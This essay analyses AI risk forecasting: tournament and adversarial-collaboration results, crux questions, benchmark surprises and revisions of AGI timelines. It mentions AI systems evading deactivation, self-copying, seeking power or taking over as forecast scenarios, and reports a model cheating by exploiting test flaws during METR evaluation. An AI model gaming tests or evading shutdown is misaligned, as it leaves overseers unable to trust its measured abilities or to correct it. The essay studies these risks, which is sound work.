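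The groups ended up far apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance of it causing a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither group had persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about AI's near future, so they mainly disputed what would happen after that. Both later turned out to have underestimated near-term progress.

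Commenters suspected that the tournament hadn't been a fair test of whether arguments change minds. One participant said that team discussion had dwindled, and another saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters may have been hearing the case for AI risk for the first time, while also considering a dozen other topics. Participants who accepted that case weren't always ready to make it. One of them, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI advances were mostly hype, and had been "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed.

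### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The institute answered these criticisms in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their dispute. The eleven skeptics who took part, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

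Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with a member of the other group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the beginning and the end, everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse so severe that the world's population or economy stayed tiny for at least a million years.

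The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median therefore went from 250 times the skeptics' median to about 170 times.

Rosenberg and colleagues also published every participant's first and last forecasts, which makes this one of the few AI studies where individual changes are visible. Here are some of the people who moved:

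| Group | First forecast | Last forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 55% | AI might take over without causing extinction |
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | Growing public concern made a slowdown of AI research more likely |
| Concerned | 21% | 18% | Hadn't previously allowed for regulation |
| Skeptic | 3% | 2% | Rose after discussions of how AI might seek power, then fell as regulation seemed likely to hold AI back |
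| Skeptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | AI could be dangerous while its control over humans is growing but incomplete |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | Cut the forecast without explanation, then doubled it because most others were higher |

In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts, five kept them and nobody raised them. The average fell by about five percentage points, and more than half of that came from one person who went from 60% to 30%. Among the skeptics, five people raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typo. Their average fell by only 0.08 points, but the average size of a change was about 0.23 points, and several skeptics at least doubled or halved their estimates. The median stayed stable despite these changes.

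Little of the movement came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who became less worried, three cited how seriously governments, experts or the public had begun to take AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to respond. Only one credited the discussions. The project had no comparison group of similar people who answered twice without debating, so we can't tell how far these forecasts would have moved anyway.

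### What each side said would change its mind

Participants spent much of their time looking for *cruxes*, which here meant events, nearly all of them by 2030, that would change their forecasts of existential catastrophe. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their forecast of existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

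| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance it happens | Skeptics: risk if it does | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
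| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| An AI acting on its own heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

These are medians, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

Skeptics wanted evidence that AI was doing harm, or at least that it could. An AI that swung an election would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold. Concerned participants cared more about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed that it had been solved in principle, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 2%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change.

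Each group said it would learn the most if people like its own members changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. If someone whose reasoning you trust becomes worried, they have probably seen evidence that would worry you too. But the median skeptic would learn nothing from alignment researchers changing their minds, which suggests that skeptics didn't trust those researchers' reasoning.

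Members of the concerned group disagreed about what it would mean if the event in the METR question happened, although the group's median would stay at 25%. Some would be more worried because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought, while others would be less worried because evaluators would have caught the danger in time.

### How much is a question worth?

An event that would transform someone's forecast isn't much use as a crux if it almost certainly won't happen. The institute therefore calculates a question's *value of information*, which combines the size of each possible update with its probability. The size of an update from an old forecast $p$ to a new forecast $q$ is

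$$D(q, p) = q\log_{10}\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_{10}\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is zero if the forecast doesn't change. The logarithms make a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would in percentage points. If $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is the crux, then

$$\text{value} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C),\, P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C),\, P(U)\big)$$

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if it did. Her other answers determine what she should think if it doesn't, because her two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to her present one:

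$$0.35 \times 28\% + 0.65 \times x = 20\%$$

So $x$ is about 15.7%. The update to 28% has a size of 0.0080 and the update to 15.7% has a size of 0.0027, which gives

$$0.35 \times 0.0080 + 0.65 \times 0.0027 \approx 0.0045$$

If Alice could learn for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, the same formula would give that answer a value of about 0.217. Her crux is worth about 2% of that, similar to the best questions for the concerned group.

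The answers to many questions would not change a forecaster's view of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's published data for the project, *adversarial-collab*, a skeptic called Eve gives a 15% chance of severe AI-assisted cyberattacks by 2030. Her risk forecast is 3% now and would still be 3% if they happened. Faster economic growth, which people often treat as a sign of transformative AI, also would not change the forecast of the median member of either group. Some participants pointed out that the United States had previously grown by 4% a year.

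The rule that possible future forecasts must average out to the present one also limits how much a skeptic can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1% without contradicting themselves, because 10% of 1% is already the whole 0.1%. One skeptic in the project estimated a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, then realized that it was probably too low already and raised it tenfold.

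The institute also calculated how much the answer to each crux would narrow the gap between a skeptic's forecast and a concerned participant's. The METR question would narrow it most. For a typical pair, with the aliases Blake and Yael, the gap was 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 points if METR found the dangerous abilities and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. The institute combined the pair's probabilities into a 22% chance of such a finding, so the gap should shrink by about one point on average, or roughly 5%. Nearly all of the narrowing would come from Yael becoming less worried because METR hadn't found the abilities.

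But Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance. With that figure in place of the compromise, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, so Yael has no reason to expect the answer to bring the two closer. The predicted convergence depends on giving some weight to Blake's lower estimate.

Better questions may exist. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, about what would change their minds, and used their answers to write 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. Those due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The most informative question in the comparison, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society failing to respond effectively, was still only about 6% as informative as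 the oracle's answer.

### Why did people move so little?

The superforecasters in the 2023 project probably didn't remain skeptical simply because they misunderstood the case for AI risk. They read a long series of essays making that case, and most of them questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups' summaries mostly matched. But the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out one important argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Three of the 11 concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, and some participants felt misunderstood.

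Another possibility is that the skeptics had already taken the arguments into account in 2022, so hearing them again added little. But that can't explain why the groups were also far apart at the end of the 2022 tournament, when critics thought the arguments were new to many superforecasters.

The argument missing from the skeptics' summary points to a deeper difference. Skeptics tended to see extinction as the end of a long chain of events, each of which might not happen. If it takes five events with a 25% chance each, the risk is about 0.1%:

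$$0.25^5 \approx 0.001$$

Concerned participants tended to see survival as the end of the chain. If survival takes five events with a 94% chance each, the risk is about 27%:

$$1 - 0.94^5 \approx 0.27$$

These invented numbers come close to the two groups' starting medians. The arithmetic is correct in both calculations, and debating any single step doesn't settle which chain to use. Skeptics also trust precedent more and theoretical arguments with many steps less. Missing information doesn't seem to fully explain disagreement elsewhere either. Sarma and colleagues observe that even coworkers with similar training who see the same evidence often disagree widely about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

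Rosenberg and colleagues describe these as differences of worldview that go beyond AI, but they asked about little except AI. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected that the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who predicts more of the same. To find out, researchers would have to study how the same people reason about other topics.

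Some of the disagreement is about speed. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median was 90% for skeptics and 88% for concerned participants). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. When the organizers asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the medians were much closer, at 30% for skeptics and 40% for concerned participants. Skeptics might give these answers because they believe the world generally changes slowly, or because they doubt that AI could act in the physical world without capable robots, a doubt several of them raised.

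It may also be too early to settle the dispute, since much of the relevant evidence may not arrive until after 2030. Events did change some people's minds during the project, and the skeptics said that demonstrations would move them more than theory. But none of the events on the list would bring the groups close to agreement. Even if METR found that AI could copy itself and evade deactivation, the median skeptic would put the risk at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Several such events together might narrow the gap more, but the organizers didn't ask about combinations.

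People don't predict their own reactions very reliably, either. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them became less worried within weeks because of the reaction to AI risk. Their answers also changed when they had longer to think. In ten-minute forecasts, their median estimate of the risk was 37% if AI caused two deadly incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first. In hour-long forecasts, the median was 17%, below the group's starting median, so the same kind of event lowered their estimate instead of raising it.

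Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked them whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, often because they had learned when each side's theory holds. These answers rely on memory, not on forecasts recorded before and after, so they may overstate how much the method changes beliefs. But scientists in such projects design a study together and see its results, while the AI forecasters mostly exchanged arguments about events decades away.

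Argument can also help people judge questions that someone can already answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change after AI systems argued about them. Judges were 4% to 10% more accurate after a debate between opposing sides than after advice from a single AI. Skeptical judges who started with the wrong answer moved toward the right one, though they improved less than judges with mainstream beliefs.

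## Do surprises about near-term AI progress change long-range forecasts?

In the 2023 project, concerned participants who became less worried cited the news more often than the debate. Since then, many AI advances have come sooner than forecasters expected. Someone who expected AI to reach a certain test score in 2030 and sees it happen in 2026 might bring their long-range forecasts forward too. LEAP's panelists have also raised their forecasts of AI's impact, but no one appears to have published an analysis of whether the people who were most surprised revised their forecasts the most.

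### From a test score to a forecast for 2040

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. A benchmark result can change someone's long-range forecast only if they hear about it, find it better than they expected, and attribute it to faster progress rather than luck or a flaw in the test. They must also believe that faster progress on the benchmark makes the long-range event more likely by the date in question.

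The last step can break even when everything else holds. Imagine two panelists, Ivan and Julia, who both give a 30% chance that AI is on a fast path. Both think a certain score is three times as likely on the fast path as on the slow one. When a model reaches that score, the odds go from 30:70 to 90:70, so both now give the fast path a 56% chance. If $T$ is the event that AI transforms society by 2040, their forecasts of it change by

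$$(0.56 - 0.30) \times \big[P(T \mid \text{fast}) - P(T \mid \text{slow})\big]$$

Ivan puts the chance of $T$ at 50% on the fast path and 20% on the slow one, so his forecast rises by eight percentage points, from 29% to 37%. Julia expects regulation and slow-moving companies to determine the pace whatever the models can do. She puts the two chances at 30% and 28%, so her forecast rises by half a percentage point.

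Real forecasters also differ in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress toward high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that advanced AI is decades away.

Some evidence supports Julia's view. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and that a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons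 estimated from benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster convinced by this evidence can be very surprised by a benchmark score and still have little reason to change a forecast for 2040.

### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has produced the clearest record of surprise. One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to this result and to the scores AI achieved on three benchmarks:

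| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

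Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

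The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. So their underestimates of AI progress don't look like part of a general tendency to underestimate change.

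### LEAP's forecasts and how soon models reached them

LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

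The score rests on very few problems, though it looks like five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models had previously solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in six. The forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but the result is weaker evidence that the forecast for 2030 was badly wrong.

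Wave 8 covered time horizons, the task lengths at which a model should succeed 50% or 80% of the time. METR estimates them by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. The 80% horizon is always shorter because models are more reliable on short tasks.

LEAP's question used the 80% measure, and the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. METR's May 8 result, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast, and the experts' forecast was only 10% higher. Even at the seven-month doubling time METR originally estimated, the horizon would reach the experts' forecast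 in about a month.

METR also publishes 50% horizons, which aren't directly comparable with LEAP's forecasts of 80% horizons. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, while the longest 80% horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. Comparing the 12 hours with the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would wrongly suggest that a model had passed the forecast before the panelists made it.

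By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results from METR's tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take humans far longer than the original tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

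Individual measurements are also uncertain. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that a plausible systematic error could more than double or halve a model's horizon, though the rate of doubling hardly changed. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often by exploiting flaws in the tests that its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

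Panelists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert gave even odds that it would happen by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, which at one doubling every seven months would be complete in the second half of 2027. The experts' median answers therefore imply a sharp slowdown after 2026, to roughly one doubling every two and a half to three years, although the medians may come from different people. Someone who expects a slowdown can see a model beat their forecast for 2026 and conclude that the slowdown will start from a higher level, so even on a single benchmark, a short-range surprise needn't bring the later date forward by much.

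### Forecasts that were too high

Not everyone has underestimated AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's review compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
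| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
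| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right for two of the five benchmarks, too low for two and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Respondents also expected far more public concern about technology than there was. Some of the starting scores were soon out of date because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the same time. o3 had already scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so respondents who knew about it were predicting a smaller rise than the table suggests.

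The review's author doubts that forecasters as a group should change their views much because of the seven-point shortfall on SWE-bench Verified, since it could be chance. That is reasonable for a gap that size, but forecasters should apply the same standard to scores that are higher than expected. If they update only on high scores, their long-range forecasts can only move to earlier dates.

Whether a result is surprising also depends on what a person expected, even among people following the same trend. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments that had made him take very fast progress seriously. In the fastest case, models would by then have had a 50% horizon of eight hours. Instead, the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. That acceleration might lead a typical forecaster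 to expect AGI sooner, but it fell short of the case Greenblatt was checking. Similarly, Claude Mythos 5 solved tasks that no public model had managed before, yet METR (2026) judged it to be a roughly on-trend advance, which would have been little surprise to people who had extended the trend.

### Does surprise carry over in the same person?

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, is one of the few people with both a short-range surprise and a more consequential forecast on record. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

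She still put the probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2026 at 10%. Automating research would take judgment and creativity, which she thought AI systems still lacked. METR's November results point to a similar gap. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Cotra's forecast stayed at 10%, but surprise may still have affected it. After she published that figure, other forecasters told her it seemed a bit high, and the new evidence then made it feel about right again. Without the surprise, she might have lowered it. A forecast can therefore stay the same because two influences cancel out. Her two forecasts also share a deadline, so they show how much a surprise about software tasks changes expectations for research as a whole, but not how much a surprise about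 this year changes expectations for 2040.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts earlier after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which they called "very unexpected". Examples from a few people who write publicly about their forecasts show that surprise and revision can go together, but not how often they do.

The 2022 tournament comes closest to testing this with a larger group. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. But a participant could score poorly by expecting too little of AI or too much of carbon capture, so accuracy doesn't directly measure surprise at AI progress. The comparison also used views on risk that participants gave in 2022, before they knew the outcomes, so it couldn't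 show whether anyone changed their mind afterward.

Superforecasters were more surprised than experts in the tournament, and in LEAP they raised their expected level of AI impact about twice as much. That fits the hypothesis, but it is only one comparison between two groups in separate projects. Some panelists may also have already taken the Olympiad result into account in their first answer, because it came in July 2025, while LEAP's first wave was still under way.

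### Why two rising averages prove little

Between LEAP's first and eighth waves, AI beat several of the panel's short-range forecasts and the panel's average long-range forecast rose. Both could be true without one having anything to do with the other. Here are four imaginary panelists, with two sets of changes they might have made on the Technological Richter Scale (TRS):

| Panelist | Score minus own forecast | Change in TRS level, version A | Change in TRS level, version B |
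|---|---|---|---|
| Kofi | 30 points | +0.4 | 0 |
| Lena | 20 points | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Marco | 10 points | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Nadia | 0 points | 0 | +0.4 |
| Average | 15 points | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The people with the biggest surprises revised the most in version A, as the hypothesis predicts, but the least in version B. The averages are identical, so a reader who sees only the averages can't tell the two versions apart.

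Something else may also have raised both numbers. Leading AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, and many panelists probably began using better AI tools at work. Either could make someone expect a larger impact by 2040, even if they never looked at a benchmark. Julia, who thinks adoption sets the pace, might find the revenue figures more persuasive than any test score.

### How a panel could test the link

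A panel can compare each person's surprise with the same person's later revision. For time horizons, a natural measure of surprise is the number of doublings between a person's forecast $m_i$ and the outcome $y$:

$$s_i = \log_2 \frac{y}{m_i}$$

If the outcome is four hours, someone who predicted two hours has a surprise of +1 doubling, and someone who predicted eight has a surprise of −1. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so doublings within that range mean little. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the measure suits forecasts of several hours.

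Analysts could then fit a regression:

$$\Delta_i = \alpha + \beta s_i + \gamma L_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the person's long-range forecast, $L_i$ is their first long-range forecast, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything the regression leaves out. The hypothesis predicts that $\beta$ is above zero. A value of 0.1 would mean that each extra doubling of surprise goes with an extra rise of 0.1 TRS levels. A change of view shared by the whole panel shows up in $\alpha$, and so does an error in METR's measurement, because it makes everyone's surprise too large or too small by the same amount.

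LEAP already has the data for a first test of whether surprises change long-range forecasts. Its panelists forecast LiveCodeBench scores in late 2025, between the two waves that asked about the TRS. But panelists who had become more optimistic between the summer and that survey would have forecast higher scores. They would then have been less surprised by the results and raised their TRS forecasts more, which could hide a real link. The time-horizon forecasts from Wave 8 avoid this problem because panelists made them in the same wave as their second TRS forecast. Once LEAP repeats the TRS question, analysts can compare surprises about time horizons with the next TRS revisions.

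Making both forecasts in one sitting has its own drawback. Everyone sees the same benchmark result, so people differ in surprise only because their forecasts differed. Someone who feels unusually skeptical that day may give low answers to both questions. Their next long-range answer will probably rise toward its usual level whether or not the result impressed them, and the regression will show a false link between surprise and revision. Including $L_i$ removes only part of this effect.

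An experiment would be more convincing. The LEAP team already plans to tell panelists how accurate their forecasts were. It could show a random half of them their own benchmark forecast next to the actual result just before asking about the TRS. The other half would see the same comparison after answering. Any difference between the two groups' answers beyond chance would come from the reminder. The test would miss some of the effect of surprise, because many panelists would already know the result.

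Sample size is a bigger obstacle. If individual TRS changes again have a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, an experiment with 264 people could reliably detect a difference between the halves only if it were at least about 0.3 levels, which is more than the experts' average rise of 0.2. The regression could detect somewhat subtler patterns, such as an extra rise of about 0.15 levels for each standard deviation of surprise.

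Panelists could also say in advance how they would react. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project did this by estimating what their risk forecasts would be if certain events happened by 2030. LEAP could ask what someone's TRS forecast would be if the 80% horizon passed eight hours by the end of 2027. If that happened, the team could compare the predicted revision with the actual one. Leaving the forecast unchanged would be consistent for someone who had said the result wouldn't matter, but would need explaining if they had expected to move by a full level.

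## What do forecasters who make large revisions say moved them?

LEAP's panelists explain each forecast, but not why it differs from their last one. A few forecasters publish a dated forecast, return to it months later and write down what changed their minds. Most of them study AI for a living and all of them chose to publish, so their cases can show how a large revision happens but not how often other experts make one. The AI Futures Project has kept one of the most detailed records. Its members pushed their dates back by years during 2025, then moved them years earlier during 2026.

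### Four reasons a date can move

A forecaster may change a date because of new data, a new estimate of a trend, a new forecasting model or a new definition of the milestone. Take an imaginary forecaster, Omar, who thinks AI will take over a company's programming once its time horizon is long enough. If the horizon is now $H$, the horizon required is $H^*$, and the horizon doubles every $D$ months, then

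$$\text{wait} = D \times \log_2\frac{H^*}{H}$$

Omar starts with a horizon of 2 hours, a requirement of 2,048 hours (about a year of full-time work) and a doubling time of six months. That makes ten doublings, or five years. Here is what each kind of change could do to his forecast:

| What changes | Omar's new assumption | New wait |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The latest AI model already has a horizon of 4 hours | 4.5 years |
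| Estimate of the trend | The horizon doubles every five months | 4.2 years |
| Forecasting model | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 3.3 years |
| Definition | The milestone covers only routine programming, which needs 512 hours | 4.0 years |

If only the definition changes, Omar still expects the same future. He can also change his forecasting model without learning anything new about AI.

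Definitions need watching in the AI Futures Project's forecasts because its members have used several milestones:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI does the work of a company's whole programming staff, if the company had 30 copies of every programmer, all as good as its best one and 30 times as fast |
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming |
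| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| AGI | AI equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work |

### A new model adds up to five years

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagined AI taking over AI research during 2027. Over the following nine months, Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthor Eli Lifland both moved their dates for a 50% chance of AGI later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists them:

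| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributes his July revision partly to corrections to the project's forecasting model, and his November one to early results from its replacement, which the project published in December. With Lifland's middle estimate for every setting, the old model predicted the superhuman coder in January 2027 if the doublings of the time horizon speed up, and in September 2028 if they stay steady. The new model predicted it in December 2031, 3.25 to 5 years later.

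The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks the five-year difference down by cause. The last column here sorts the causes into the kinds of change that Omar could make:

| Cause | Years added | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than expected | 0.6 | Data |
| Other new settings, mostly about how time horizons grow | 0.4 | Trend |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and research staff | 1 | Trend |
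| Less help from AI in the years before the milestone | 2 | Model |
| Limits on computing power for experiments | 1 | Model |

Only about seven months of the five years came from AI progress falling short of expectations. The authors, too, concluded that better modeling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

The two-year item came mostly from correcting mistakes. The old model assumed that software discoveries never became harder to find, so doubling researchers' output would permanently double the pace of progress. It also overestimated how much AI systems well short of the milestone would speed up research, and a programming bug caused about half of that overestimate.

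The forecasters set their own dates using both the model and their judgment. In April 2025, two versions of the old model gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland forecast 2030 because he suspected that the model had undiscovered flaws. His forecast therefore already included part of the correction. Kokotajlo had a strong feeling that fully automated coding was less than five years away. In December he decided that his intuitions were probably wrong, and he moved his dates later mainly because of the model.

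### What the headlines compared

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. The AI Futures Project replied that the newspapers had compared two different statistics. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, not the year by which they gave even odds.

A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be years away from her median. Suppose she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. A reporter who compared the forecaster's earlier most likely year with her later median would report a two-year delay even if her forecast hadn't changed. Some outlets also attributed the forecast shown first on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although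 it used Lifland's settings.

On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's date for AGI had moved about two and a half years later since April 2025, and Lifland's about three and a half. Newspapers had measured the delay from the wrong starting point, which was an easy mistake given the format of *AI 2027*. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explains that the authors wanted a plausible scenario that followed events all the way through. Such a scenario has to happen in a particular year, and many readers took that year for a confident prediction.

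### Spring and summer 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo had also written down what would change his mind next. He would expect AI milestones sooner if benchmark trends continued at the same pace, although he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely. He would also move his forecast earlier if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled.

The benchmark trends didn't slow down. In April 2026 both forecasters brought their dates for an automated coder forward, and they did so again in August:

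| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April revision, including new data from three AI models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) and a new estimate of the trend. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. They did so partly because of the new results, partly because METR had improved its measurements, and partly because they had re-examined the old results.

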